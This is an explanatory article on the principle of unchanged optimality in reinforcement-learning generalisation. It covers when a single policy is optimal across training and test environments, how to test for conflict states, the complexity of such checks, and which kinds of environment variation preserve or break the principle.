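# The principle of unchanged optimality in reinforcement-learning generalisation, and when it holds

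## What does the principle say, and where does it come from?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. An agent can do well in the environment where it trained and badly in one that differs only slightly, so researchers also test agents in environments not used in training. The principle of unchanged optimality is that, in such tests, a single way of behaving should be the best possible in every training and test environment. Irpan and Song (2019) proposed it in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* as a rule for designing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare algorithms.

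The principle constrains the test, not the agent. If no single policy is best in every environment, even a perfect learner must lose reward in some of them. Its score then reflects both how well it learned and how much the best policy differs between environments.

### One robot, many gravities

When a simulated robot learns to walk, a program receives readings from the robot's joints at every time step, sets the torque of each motor, and gets a reward, for example for the distance covered. The rule that turns readings into torques is called the policy, written π. An episode is one run, from a starting position until the robot falls or time runs out.

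The usual mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a dynamics function that yields the next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect over an episode:

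$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Irpan and Song note that values below 1 are useful in training, while researchers commonly set γ to 1 when they measure actual performance. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. In a single MDP whose state is fully visible, under mild conditions, some policy that uses only the current state is optimal, so the principle rules nothing out within one such environment.

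If gravity varies, each value gives a different MDP with the same robot, and together these MDPs form an environment family. The number that identifies each member is the context, $c$ (Irpan and Song write θ), and $R_c(\pi)$ is the return of π in the environment with context $c$. A context can alter the rewards, the dynamics, the starting states or what the agent observes. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the whole collection a contextual MDP and require that the context change only between episodes. Gravity is a physically meaningful context, but a context can also be an arbitrary label, such as the random seed that determines each level in Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. The standard Procgen protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full distribution of levels.

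Kirk and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the agent knows the context. In their definition, the full state of the world consists of the ordinary state and the context, and the agent may receive both or only part of this. In many tasks built on MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, the agent receives only the position and velocity of each joint. Gravity affects acceleration, which, as Irpan and Song point out, can't be determined from velocity at a single moment. A robot that acts only on its current readings therefore can't tell strong gravity from weak. If the two require different torques, the problem is partially observed, meaning that the observation leaves out something that affects which action is best.

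### Averages over environments

To train the robot, a researcher draws $n$ gravities $c_1, \dots, c_n$ from some distribution and looks for a policy with a high average return over them. What the researcher wants is a high average over the whole distribution. Irpan and Song write the two objectives as follows (with $c$ for their θ):

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{c_i}(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\, R_c(\pi)$$

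The generalisation gap is the expected value of $J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$. In practice, researchers estimate $J$ by running the policy in freshly drawn test environments, so the measured gap is the average training return minus the average test return. A robot that has in effect memorised a good gait for each of ten training gravities, but stumbles at gravities in between, has a large gap.

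Irpan and Song assume throughout that training and test environments come from the same distribution. They set aside harder cases, such as when the robot trains under gravities near the Earth's and then has to walk on the Moon. The assumption matters for the gap as they define it, but much less for the principle, which concerns every environment in the two sets, however they were chosen.

### The statement

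Informally, then, a benchmark satisfies the principle if a single policy is optimal in all of its environments at once. To write this down, let Π be the policy class, the set of policies under consideration, and let $R^{*}_c$ be the best return achievable in environment $c$, including by a policy that someone built for that environment alone. The principle becomes:

$$\text{there is a } \pi \in \Pi \text{ such that } R_c(\pi) = R^{*}_c \text{ for every } c \text{ in training and test}$$

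A policy of this kind is jointly optimal, which is a much stronger condition than having the best average return. Suppose there are two equally likely gravities and three gaits (the numbers are invented). A firm stride gets a return of 100 under strong gravity and 20 under weak, a bounding gait gets the reverse, and a cautious shuffle gets 70 under both. The shuffle has the highest average, 70 against 60 for each of the others, so any method that maximises average return should find it. Yet it is optimal under neither gravity, and if these are the only three policies, no jointly optimal policy exists.

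*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) calls the average shortfall of a policy from the best return in each environment, $R^{*}_c$, its optimality gap. Over the distribution of contexts, the principle holds when some policy in the class has an optimality gap of zero. No policy can beat $R^{*}_c$ in any environment, so the gap is zero only if the policy is optimal in every environment, apart from contexts of probability zero. In the example, the best average return is 70 and the average of the best returns is 100, so the optimality gap for the shuffle is 30.

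The principle guarantees only that some policy is best both in each individual environment and on average. Irpan and Song stress that even when the principle holds, a policy that maximises the training average need not maximise the test average.

### Optimal among which policies, and against what?

The formal statement contains two choices that the original paper leaves partly implicit. One is the policy class. Irpan and Song note that "the underlying policy space" may not contain a joint optimum, and that changing a policy's inputs changes the set of possible policies, which makes approaches hard to compare. But they do not include the policy class in the principle, even though it can determine whether the principle holds. A memoryless policy acts only on the current joint readings. A history-dependent policy can also use earlier readings and actions, so it may infer gravity from how fast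 a leg drops. A context-conditioned policy receives gravity as an input. With the same robot and the same gravities, the principle can fail for memoryless policies and hold for context-conditioned ones. It is therefore more precise to say that a benchmark satisfies or violates the principle for a given policy class.

The other choice is the comparator, the standard against which a policy counts as optimal. Benjamins and colleagues formally define an optimal policy for a contextual MDP in a way that closely matches the principle. The policy must achieve the highest return in every context among all policies in its class Π. They add that such a policy need not exist. This definition is natural, but it means the principle can hold even when every policy in the class is bad. Suppose a controller can produce only one fixed sequence of torques. Its policy class has a single member, which is trivially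 the best in the class under every gravity, so the principle holds even though the robot falls over each time. Defining $R^{*}_c$ as the best return that any policy could achieve in environment $c$ avoids this problem.

That stricter comparator has its own drawback when policies depend on history. A robot that has to work out the gravity may waste its first few steps and so earn less than a specialist for lunar gravity, which wastes none. The principle then fails, strictly speaking, even if no robot without advance knowledge could have done better. Irpan and Song's wording, "a policy optimal for each individual MDP", fits the strict comparator best. Yet they also list policies with memory among the ways to recover the principle, which is exactly right only if the robot can identify the gravity without losing any reward. Comparing the robot instead with the best average return possible for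 an agent that starts each episode without knowing the gravity could not separate good benchmarks from bad ones, because some policy always attains that return or comes arbitrarily close to it.

Some theoretical work avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent knows the context. In *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs with General Offline Function* (2026), the agent observes the context at the start of every episode and is compared with a context-dependent policy that is optimal in each context. Such a policy exists because it can be constructed by using each context's own optimal policy.

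### Why supervised learning seldom raises the question

Irpan and Song reach the principle by analogy with supervised learning, where a program learns from examples, each an input $x$ labelled with its correct answer $y$. People who train image classifiers often flip pictures or change their brightness to get more training data. This works because an altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. The analogous change in reinforcement learning is to repaint the walls of a video game with random textures, which doesn't change the best action in each situation. From these cases they conclude that changes between environments should leave at least one policy optimal in all of them.

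In supervised learning the rule comes almost for free. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong an answer is, and the aim is a function $f$ with a low average loss. Provided the inputs are all different and $f$ can be any function at all, $f$ can give each input its own best label without affecting what it does with the others. Minimising the average is then the same as minimising every term separately:

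$$\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\hat{y}} \ell\big(\hat{y}, y_i\big)$$

For a family of environments, the corresponding equation can fail, as it did for the three gaits, because the policy may not observe which environment it is in. In supervised learning, the function receives the input the researcher sampled, whereas the robot's policy receives only joint readings and not the sampled gravity. Two different gravities can produce identical readings, and a memoryless policy must then respond to both in the same way.

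The contrast is not absolute, though. When the same input appears in a dataset with two different labels, there may be no function that minimises every individual loss. Irpan and Song's claim that such a function exists for any dataset and any loss function is therefore too strong, although it holds when each input has one label, as in their own example, where a picture cannot be both a dog and a cat. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses papayas as an example. Two fruits of the same colour and softness may taste different, so no function of colour and softness can be right about both. The best it can do is compromise, which means predicting the more common taste if the loss counts mistakes. This is the same problem as in the shuffling robot example, and the remedy is similar, namely to measure something else about the fruit.

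Restricting the functions also causes trouble, since a class of very simple functions may contain none that fits even a perfectly consistent dataset. The realizability assumption, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call it, is that some function in the chosen class makes no errors. Agnostic learning drops that assumption and requires only a function nearly as good as the best in the class. The principle of unchanged optimality is, roughly, a realizability assumption for families of environments. The problem is not unique to reinforcement learning, but it is likely to be more severe there. A set of photographs may contain a few ambiguous pictures, but when gravity varies and the robot cannot sense it, nearly every reading is ambiguous, and a wrong action also changes which states the robot reaches next.

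### A workshop paper and its reception

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* went online on 2 June 2019, when its authors, Irpan and Song, both worked at Google Brain. It appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, in the workshop *Understanding and Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, whose call for papers asked, among other things, for definitions of generalisation in reinforcement learning. Several groups had recently begun to build families of training and test environments, and Irpan and Song observed that the designers usually relied on intuition, with no guarantee that the resulting problem was well-founded.

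The paper is very short and reports no experiments. It argues from small examples, and an appendix uses ideas from cryptography to construct extreme ones. In his blog post *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, Irpan recalls that the paper grew out of discussions in which he noticed that the ideas were "both clearly correct and not written down anywhere". He summarises the principle as saying that if you change the dynamics, you should make the change observable to the policy. This is a good working rule, but it differs slightly from the principle. It leaves out changes to the reward, and it is stricter than the principle when a hidden change doesn't affect the best action.

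It is hard to dispute that the logical part of the principle is "clearly correct": a policy cannot be optimal in two environments that require different actions if it cannot tell them apart. The "should" is more open to argument. Irpan and Song themselves grant that a policy with the best average return may be enough in practice for someone who wants a robust robot rather than one that is optimal under each gravity setting. They object to settling for the average mostly on theoretical grounds, because the best policy for the training set may then no longer match the policy one finally wants.

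The idea reached a wider audience through the survey by Kirk and colleagues, who adopt it as a requirement on benchmarks. They invoke it mainly where the reward varies. If one episode rewards a robot for walking left and the next for walking right, a single policy often needs some indication of the goal to solve both. They ask designers of these benchmarks to pay special attention to the principle, but concede that it is often difficult or impossible to verify when rewards vary. But in their conclusion, they call the principle a restriction and recommend more work on continual reinforcement learning, in which agents keep learning as their environment changes, as a way around it.

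## How can one tell whether a single optimal policy exists?

If a family of environments is small enough to write down in full, one can check the principle by working out the best actions in each environment separately and then seeing whether they are compatible. This is easy if the policy has to be optimal from every state, but it can become much harder if only the return from the start of the episode counts.

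### Comparing the best actions in each state

Take a single environment with context $c$. The value of a state, $V^*_c(s)$, is the highest return the agent can expect from there on. The Q-value of an action, $Q^*_c(s,a)$, is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and behaves optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V^*_c(s')\,\big], \qquad V^*_c(s) = \max_a Q^*_c(s,a)$$

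Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. The set of optimal actions, $A^*_c(s)$, contains every action whose Q-value equals $V^*_c(s)$, so it contains several actions when there is a tie.

The test rests on a standard theorem, which Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a memoryless policy is optimal from every state exactly when it chooses only optimal actions in each state. Now apply this to every environment in the family. In state $s$, the policy must choose an action that belongs to $A^*_c(s)$ for every $c$. Conversely, if every state has such an action, choosing one in each state gives a policy that is optimal everywhere. So a memoryless policy that is optimal from every state in every environment exists exactly when

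$$\bigcap_{c} A^*_c(s) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where the intersection runs over the environments in which $s$ occurs. A state that fails this test is a conflict state. Randomising doesn't help, because every action that the policy sometimes takes has to lie in all of the sets.

The test assumes that the agent sees the whole ordinary state and that only the context is hidden. If two states also look the same to the agent, it must act the same way in both, so it is no longer enough for each state to have its own action that is optimal in every context.

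The test can mislead when the discount factor γ is 1. Suppose a gate opens with the left button in one environment and the right button in the other, and pressing the wrong button carries no penalty. Without discounting or a deadline, pressing left counts as optimal in both environments, since the agent can always press right later. Yet a policy that always presses left never opens the gate in the second environment. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives an example in which a memoryless policy reaches its target with certainty in both environments only if it chooses between two actions at random. A discount factor below 1 removes the difficulty because delay then lowers the return.

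Benjamins and colleagues illustrate a conflict with three environments that share the same three states. In the first, action $a_0$ leads to a state that gives a reward of 10. In the second, the dynamics differ, and $a_0$ leads to a state that gives a reward of 1. In the third, $a_0$ leads to the same state as in the first, but the reward there is now 1. Suppose the other action, $a_1$, gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 10 in the other two. The sets of optimal actions at the start are then $\{a_0\}$, $\{a_1\}$ and $\{a_1\}$, so no action is optimal in all three environments.

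The second and third environments are compatible with each other, even though one changes the dynamics and the other changes the reward, because compatibility depends only on which action is best. Over all three environments, the best single policy always takes $a_1$ and averages 7. Three specialist policies, one per environment, average 10, so the single policy's optimality gap is 3.

### From conflict states to the need for context

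Benjamins and colleagues turn the example into a proposition about two environments. Either some memoryless policy is optimal in both, or the optimal policies differ in at least one state. In their proof sketch, they try to build the common policy from an optimal policy for the first environment, defined only on the states reachable there. They keep its action wherever that action is also optimal in the second environment, and add an optimal action for each state that occurs only in the second. If this works for every state, the resulting policy is optimal in both environments. It can fail only at a state where the first policy's action is not optimal in the second environment.

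Their main theorem is that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist for every family if and only if the policy is conditioned on the context. Conditioning is sufficient because, as before, a policy that receives $c$ can copy the specialist for $c$. To see that it is necessary, suppose two environments have no optimal policy in common. By the proposition, their optimal actions differ in some state, and a policy that sees only the state cannot take both.

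The theorem shows only that some families require more than the current state. The proof also compares context-conditioned policies only with memoryless ones, so it does not rule out a history-dependent policy that works without being told the context. Benjamins and colleagues note that a single policy can avoid the conflict when the observations implicitly encode the context, though they do not consider this reliable.

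The proof sketch for the proposition ends with a stronger claim, that the common policy exists if and only if no state reachable in both environments has different optimal actions in the two. This is not quite right. Suppose that going left and going right are equally good in the first environment, while only going right is optimal in the second. The construction may happen to start from a policy that goes left, and it then produces a false conflict. Comparing whole sets of optimal actions, as in the test above, fixes this. A second problem remains, because an agent may be able to reach a state without having any reason to go there.

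### Conflicts that an optimal policy never meets

Suppose that, in each of two environments, an agent can either exit or enter a room. Exiting ends the episode with a reward of 1. Entering gives no immediate reward, and the agent must then choose left or right. Left gives 0.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and right gives the reverse. The room is a conflict state that the agent can reach in both environments. But a policy that exits immediately gets 1 in both, the maximum possible in either, so it is jointly optimal in the sense of the principle, whatever it would have done in the room.

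Grand-Clément calls a policy optimal if it earns the highest return from the given starting distribution, and uniformly optimal if it does so from every possible starting state. The two definitions are equivalent when an episode has some chance of starting in any state. Otherwise, an optimal policy can choose bad actions in states it never visits. Benjamins and colleagues define optimality by the return, as does the principle, so the state-by-state test is sufficient but not necessary for a single optimal policy to exist.

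A short calculation gives the exact condition. If one writes the return as a sum over time steps and adds and subtracts the value of each state along the way, the intermediate terms cancel and the policy's shortfall in environment $c$ becomes

$$R^*_c - R_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,c}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V^*_c(s_t) - Q^*_c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so the shortfall is zero exactly when the policy takes an optimal action in every state it visits in that environment. A jointly optimal policy must do this in every environment, but its actions in states it never visits don't matter.

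The harm a conflict does thus depends on the reward the agent could get by avoiding it. If the right choice in the room gave a reward of 2 instead of 0.5, both specialists would enter. A memoryless policy would then average at most 1, whether it entered or not, and the principle would fail. Even in the harmless version, the conflict may matter for a real agent that sometimes enters by mistake, because joint optimality from the start does not guarantee that such an agent recovers well.

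### Agreement in pairs is not enough

The proposition covers two environments, and it is tempting to extend it by checking a larger family pair by pair. This doesn't work. Suppose an agent faces three doors and has a single attempt to open one. In each of three environments a different door is locked, and either of the others pays 1. The optimal sets are

$$\{a_1, a_2\}, \quad \{a_2, a_3\}, \quad \{a_1, a_3\}$$

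Any two of the three environments share an unlocked door, but no door is unlocked in all three. A memoryless policy can average at most 2/3, while the specialists average 1.

If the first two environments are for training and the third is for testing, the principle holds in training because always taking $a_2$ is optimal in both environments. But that policy earns nothing in the third. Adding the test environment breaks the principle, even though that environment shares an optimal policy with each of the other two separately. The same can happen with any number of actions. If there are ten doors and a different one is locked in each of ten environments, any nine environments share an optimal policy, but all ten do not. Verifying the principle on a sample of environments therefore doesn't verify it for the distribution they came from.

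If a state has $k$ actions and none of them is optimal in every environment, then each action is suboptimal in at least one environment. Choosing one such environment for each action gives a set of at most $k$ environments in which no single action is always optimal. With only two actions, it is therefore enough to check pairs of environments.

### Nearly optimal in every environment

Exact agreement is hard to achieve when actions are continuous. If a robot's legs get slightly heavier, the best torque probably changes slightly, so the two sets of optimal actions don't overlap. Under the test, this counts as a conflict, even though a torque in between might be nearly optimal in both cases.

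Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, draw a distinction meant to separate such mild conflicts from severe ones. They rescale returns between a fixed low and a fixed high value for each type of task, written $\bar{R}$, and look at the context in which a policy falls furthest short of the specialist. A family is non-overlapping if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every memoryless policy π without access to the context satisfies

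$$\max_{c}\big(\bar{R}_c(\pi^*_c) - \bar{R}_c(\pi)\big) \geq \varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*_c$ is an optimal policy for context $c$. Otherwise the family is overlapping, and a single policy can come as close as one likes to the best return in every context.

Taken literally, this definition counts more families as non-overlapping than its inventors intend, because any positive ε will do, however small. With finitely many states, actions and contexts, some memoryless policy attains the smallest possible worst-case shortfall, so a family is overlapping exactly when a jointly optimal memoryless policy exists. The robot with slightly heavier legs would then count as non-overlapping, with a tiny ε. In practice, Benad and colleagues assign their labels partly by how well strong agents without context perform. It would be cleaner to fix a tolerance in advance, say 5% of the range of returns, and check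 whether any single policy stays within it.

The practical labels are still informative. A simulated walker whose gravity and motor strength vary counts as overlapping. This is compatible with the gravity example in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, because the optimal torques for two gravities may differ while one robust gait does nearly as well as a gait specialised for either. How much performance the robust gait loses depends on the range of gravities and the task.

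The clearest non-overlapping case is actuator inversion, in which the same motor command has opposite effects in two environments. With $c = +1$ for normal wiring and $c = -1$ for reversed wiring, the dynamics are

$$P^{c}(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, c \cdot a)$$

The argument that a memoryless policy fails here takes only a few lines. Let $-\pi$ be the policy that gives the opposite command whenever π would give a command. Running π with reversed wiring should have the same return as running −π with normal wiring, so $R_{-1}(\pi) = R_{+1}(-\pi)$. Now suppose that a policy and its opposite can never both do well under normal wiring, in the sense that their returns add up to at most $2\Delta$. Then for every memoryless policy

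$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{+1}(\pi) + R_{-1}(\pi)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{+1}(\pi) + R_{+1}(-\pi)\big) \leq \Delta$$

If each specialist earns 100 and Δ is 50, no memoryless policy can average more than half of what the specialists get.

The argument depends almost entirely on the supposition about π and −π, which has to be checked for each task. It is plausible when there is one goal and reversing the commands drives the agent away from it. It fails for an agent in the middle of a corridor with equal rewards at both ends. A policy that always pushes right reaches one end under normal wiring and the other end under reversed wiring, and it is optimal in both. So opposite effects break the principle only if the task also makes one direction better than the other.

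### The cost of checking

The state-by-state test takes little computation when one can list the states, actions and environments. Standard algorithms solve each environment in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the environment's description, and comparing the optimal sets adds little work.

If only the return from the start counts, ties between optimal actions make the problem harder. Without ties, each environment has only one optimal action in every state that an optimal policy visits, and one only has to check that these actions agree across environments. When several actions are optimal, the choice among them determines which states the agent visits later, and therefore which conflicts it encounters.

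*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) shows how severe this can be. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause becomes an environment with three steps. The states are variables, and the agent's action sets the current variable to true or false. The agent earns a reward of 1 as soon as its choice satisfies the clause, and otherwise moves on to the next variable. Each environment is trivial to solve on its own. But a memoryless policy must give each variable the same value in every environment, so it earns the full reward in all of them exactly when its values satisfy every clause.

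With the clauses "x or y or z" and "x or y or not z", an agent that reaches z has one chance left, and the two environments then require opposite actions, so z is a conflict state. Setting x to true satisfies both clauses at the first step and avoids the conflict. Such an assignment is easy to find for two clauses, but finding one for thousands amounts to solving 3-SAT. Brown concludes that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it has a polynomial-time method only if every problem in NP does, and NP is a huge class widely believed to contain problems with no such method. Even guaranteeing a fixed fraction above 7/8 of the best average is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

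The question is much easier to answer when only the rewards differ across the family. Grand-Clément's notes show that a fixed policy's return is linear in the rewards if the dynamics and starting states stay the same. The policy's average return over the family is therefore its return in one ordinary environment with averaged rewards. Solving that environment gives the best average return a memoryless policy can achieve, and a jointly optimal policy exists exactly when this equals the average of the specialists' returns. For instance, in the first and third of Benjamins and colleagues' environments, both actions have an averaged reward of 5.5, while each specialist earns 10.

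Most research on the computational question concerns policies with memory. Raskin and Sankur introduced multiple-environment MDPs, in which the environments share states and actions but differ in dynamics. One motivation was medicine, where a treatment guideline may have to work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart in advance, though a patient's response may reveal the group. The usual aim is to reach some target. A policy that does so with probability 1 in every environment is jointly optimal in this sense, because no policy specialised to one environment could do better.

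*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two card games. In the first, someone removes one card from a deck, and the player may draw a card, put it back and reshuffle as often as desired before naming the missing one. The player wins with probability 1, whichever card is missing, by waiting until 51 different cards have appeared. In the second, someone instead adds a duplicate of one card, and the player can only guess that the duplicated card is the one drawn most often. More draws bring the chance of success as close to 1 as desired but never to 1. So in the second game no policy is jointly optimal, although the optimality gap can be arbitrarily small.

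For any fixed number of environments, polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether one policy succeeds with probability 1 in all of them. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen et al., 2024) shows that, for a broad class of goals, the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of environments can grow. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and are probably harder than NP-complete ones. A successful policy may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. Chatterjee and colleagues find the same complexity for deciding whether the probability of success can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 in every environment.

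These problems are still easier than their counterparts in general partially observed settings, some of which no algorithm can solve. They are easier because the context stays fixed, so once the agent has seen something that is impossible in one environment, it can rule that environment out for good.

The question is also easier to answer when success must be certain. Raskin and Sankur prove that if one instead specifies a success probability for each environment, deciding whether a single policy can achieve them all is NP-hard, even with only two environments and an agent that can never return to a state it has left.

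Finding the best compromise when the principle fails is a different problem, and its difficulty depends on what counts as best. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study the highest reward a policy can guarantee in the worst environment over a fixed number of steps. Finding this reward is PSPACE-complete for history-dependent policies. For policies that see only the current state and the time, they prove that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem whose complexity lies between NP and PSPACE.

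Part of the difficulty is that the policy with the best worst-case performance may have to randomise. If one action succeeds only in the first environment and another only in the second, choosing between them by coin flip succeeds with probability one half in each environment, while always choosing the same action fails in one of them. However, Brown shows that randomising does not improve the best average performance if the policy may depend on the time step.

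Operations researchers call a problem a multi-model MDP when the aim is the best weighted average return across environments. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) looks for the best deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the time. Ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, does not apply directly because a state no longer has a single value. An action's value depends on which environment the agent is probably in, and that can depend on the earlier choices that led the agent to the state. History-dependent policies could do better in principle, but in the paper's experiments the existing algorithms for finding them produced worse policies than the paper's simpler method.

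All of these results assume a complete description of every environment. For a robot with continuous joint angles, or a game that the agent sees as images, nobody can list the optimal actions. Benjamins and colleagues suggest training a separate agent in each environment and using its return to estimate the best achievable return there. Comparing a single policy's returns with these estimates can give evidence about the principle but can't settle it. The policy may fall short because it was trained badly, or match the estimates because the separate agents were not optimal either.

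## Which differences between environments keep the principle, and which break it?

Environments in a family can differ in their starting states, observations, dynamics or rewards. Kirk and colleagues classified 55 benchmark families by which of these vary. Starting states vary in 42 families, observations in 29, rewards in 20 and dynamics in 19. The counts overlap because 34 families vary in more than one way. Ten families vary only observations, nine only starting states, one only dynamics and none only rewards. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to engineering effort, since rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A designer who varies the reward must also find a way to tell the agent about it for the principle to hold.

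The principle holds or fails depending on whether two situations can look the same to the agent but require different actions. The type of variation doesn't settle this, but it is a good guide to when the principle is likely to fail. Changes to starting states or appearance usually preserve the principle, while hidden changes to dynamics or rewards often break it.

### Starting states

Suppose that the environments differ only in where episodes begin. The Q-value of an action depends on what happens from the current state onwards, not on how the episode began, so it is the same in every environment. The optimal actions in each state are therefore also the same, and there are no conflict states. If the agent observes the state, a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal in every environment.

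Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of variation by training agents on some random seeds and testing them on 100 others. In one task, Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a two-link arm whose starting position and velocity depend on the seed. Agents trained on very few seeds did worse on the test seeds, but about ten training seeds were enough for good generalisation. A jointly optimal policy exists however many seeds there are, so the poor results with few training seeds reflect what the agents learned, not a flaw in the test.

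The state can include much more than the agent's position. In Maze, a Procgen game introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the agent controls a mouse looking for cheese. By default the agent sees the whole maze, so a new maze is another starting state.

In RandomMazes, an earlier test from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), the agent sees only a patch of 9 by 9 cells, while the mazes measure up to 25 by 25. Two junctions can then look identical although the goal is to the left in one maze and to the right in the other, so a memoryless policy can't be optimal in both. For an agent with memory, whether the principle holds depends on the reward. The agent gets a fixed reward for reaching the goal within 500 steps, so without discounting, a long search that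 succeeds in time earns as much as a short one. The paper's agent, which had memory and trained on an unlimited supply of mazes, solved about 99% of new ones, so not knowing the layout lowers the success rate by at most about one percentage point. If the reward depended on speed, a specialist that knew the way would have a real advantage.

### Appearance

Some benchmarks keep the states, dynamics and rewards fixed and change only how things look. In CoinRun, the main environment in Cobbe and colleagues' 2018 paper, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Its random background textures are the kind of change Irpan and Song started from, and they don't break the principle.

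Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general recipe. The observation of state $s$ in context $c$ is

$$\phi_c(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_c(s)\big)$$

where $f$ produces features that are the same in every environment, such as the player and the monsters, $g_c$ produces features that vary, such as the background, and $h$ combines them. If $f$ preserves everything that matters for choosing an action, a policy that uses only $f(s)$ and ignores the rest can be jointly optimal.

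Their simplest experiment makes this precise. The best action is a linear function of the state, $a = Ps$. The agent sees $Fs$, where the matrix $F$ is fixed, and $G_c s$, where $G_c$ varies. Both matrices preserve all the information in the state, in the sense that $F^\top F = G_c^\top G_c = I$. In a single environment, the agent can use any mixture of the two:

$$\alpha P F^\top (F s) + (1-\alpha) P G_c^\top (G_c s) = P s$$

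Every value of α gives the optimal action in environment $c$. In another environment $c'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P G_c^\top G_{c'} s$, which is generally wrong. Setting α to 1 removes that term and gives a policy that is optimal in every environment. So the principle holds, even though training in a single environment gives no reason to prefer that policy.

For the principle to hold, the agent must be able to recover the relevant facts from features shared across environments, without already knowing the context. Suppose a player should collect apples and avoid pears, which differ only in colour, and the designer swaps the two colours in half the levels. Each level, taken separately, still preserves all the relevant information, since someone who knows which colouring applies can identify every fruit. But an agent that doesn't know sees a red fruit that is good in some levels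 and bad in others, so the principle fails.

The principle can hold even when states are hard to recover from observations. An appendix to *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* gives an example in which every environment turns states into observations with the same hash function, which is very hard to reverse. Different states produce different observations, so some policy is optimal in every environment, but finding it requires an impractically large amount of experience.

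A change in appearance can also remove information. Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of CoinRun's training images with random colours. A rectangle may hide an obstacle and make a dangerous scene look like a safe one, which strictly speaking violates the principle for the altered images. Occasional violations during training can still be helpful. The rectangles improved performance on new levels, presumably because they seldom hid anything important for long.

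### Dynamics

Hidden gravity is Irpan and Song's main example of a broken principle. It is easiest to follow with a machine much simpler than a walking robot. Suppose a motor pushes a weight of mass $m$ upwards with force $u$, and the agent observes only the weight's height and its velocity $v$. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the velocity changes according to

$$\frac{v_{t+1} - v_t}{\Delta t} = \frac{u_t}{m} - g$$

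where $g$ is the strength of gravity. The task is to hold the weight still at a certain height. Once it is there, the right force is $mg$, which for a mass of 1 kg is about 9.8 newtons on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon. The agent observes the same thing in both places, the target height and a velocity of zero. If it pushes with 9.8 newtons, the weight shoots upwards on the Moon. If it pushes with 1.6, the weight falls on Earth. This is a conflict state, and a memoryless policy has no way around it.

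To work out the gravity, the agent needs two successive velocities and the force it applied between them:

$$g = \frac{u_t}{m} - \frac{v_{t+1} - v_t}{\Delta t}$$

The same reasoning applies to a simulated walker in MuJoCo, although its many joints and the forces from the ground complicate the equations. Friction is just as hard to detect, because a robot standing still can have the same readings on ice as on concrete, and the difference shows only when it pushes off. Irpan and Song also mention changes to the time between simulator steps, which the readings at a single moment don't reveal either.

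A hidden change in dynamics doesn't break the principle if the best action stays the same. On a straight race track, full throttle is best on both dry and wet asphalt, as long as the wheels don't spin. Before a bend, a wet road requires earlier braking. So the principle can hold for a family of straight tracks and fail once the designer adds a bend, even with the same hidden differences in friction. A cap on the score can also preserve the principle. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for every time step it keeps a pole balanced, up to a maximum. A policy that reaches the maximum with every pole length is jointly optimal, even if a specialist for long poles would push the cart differently.

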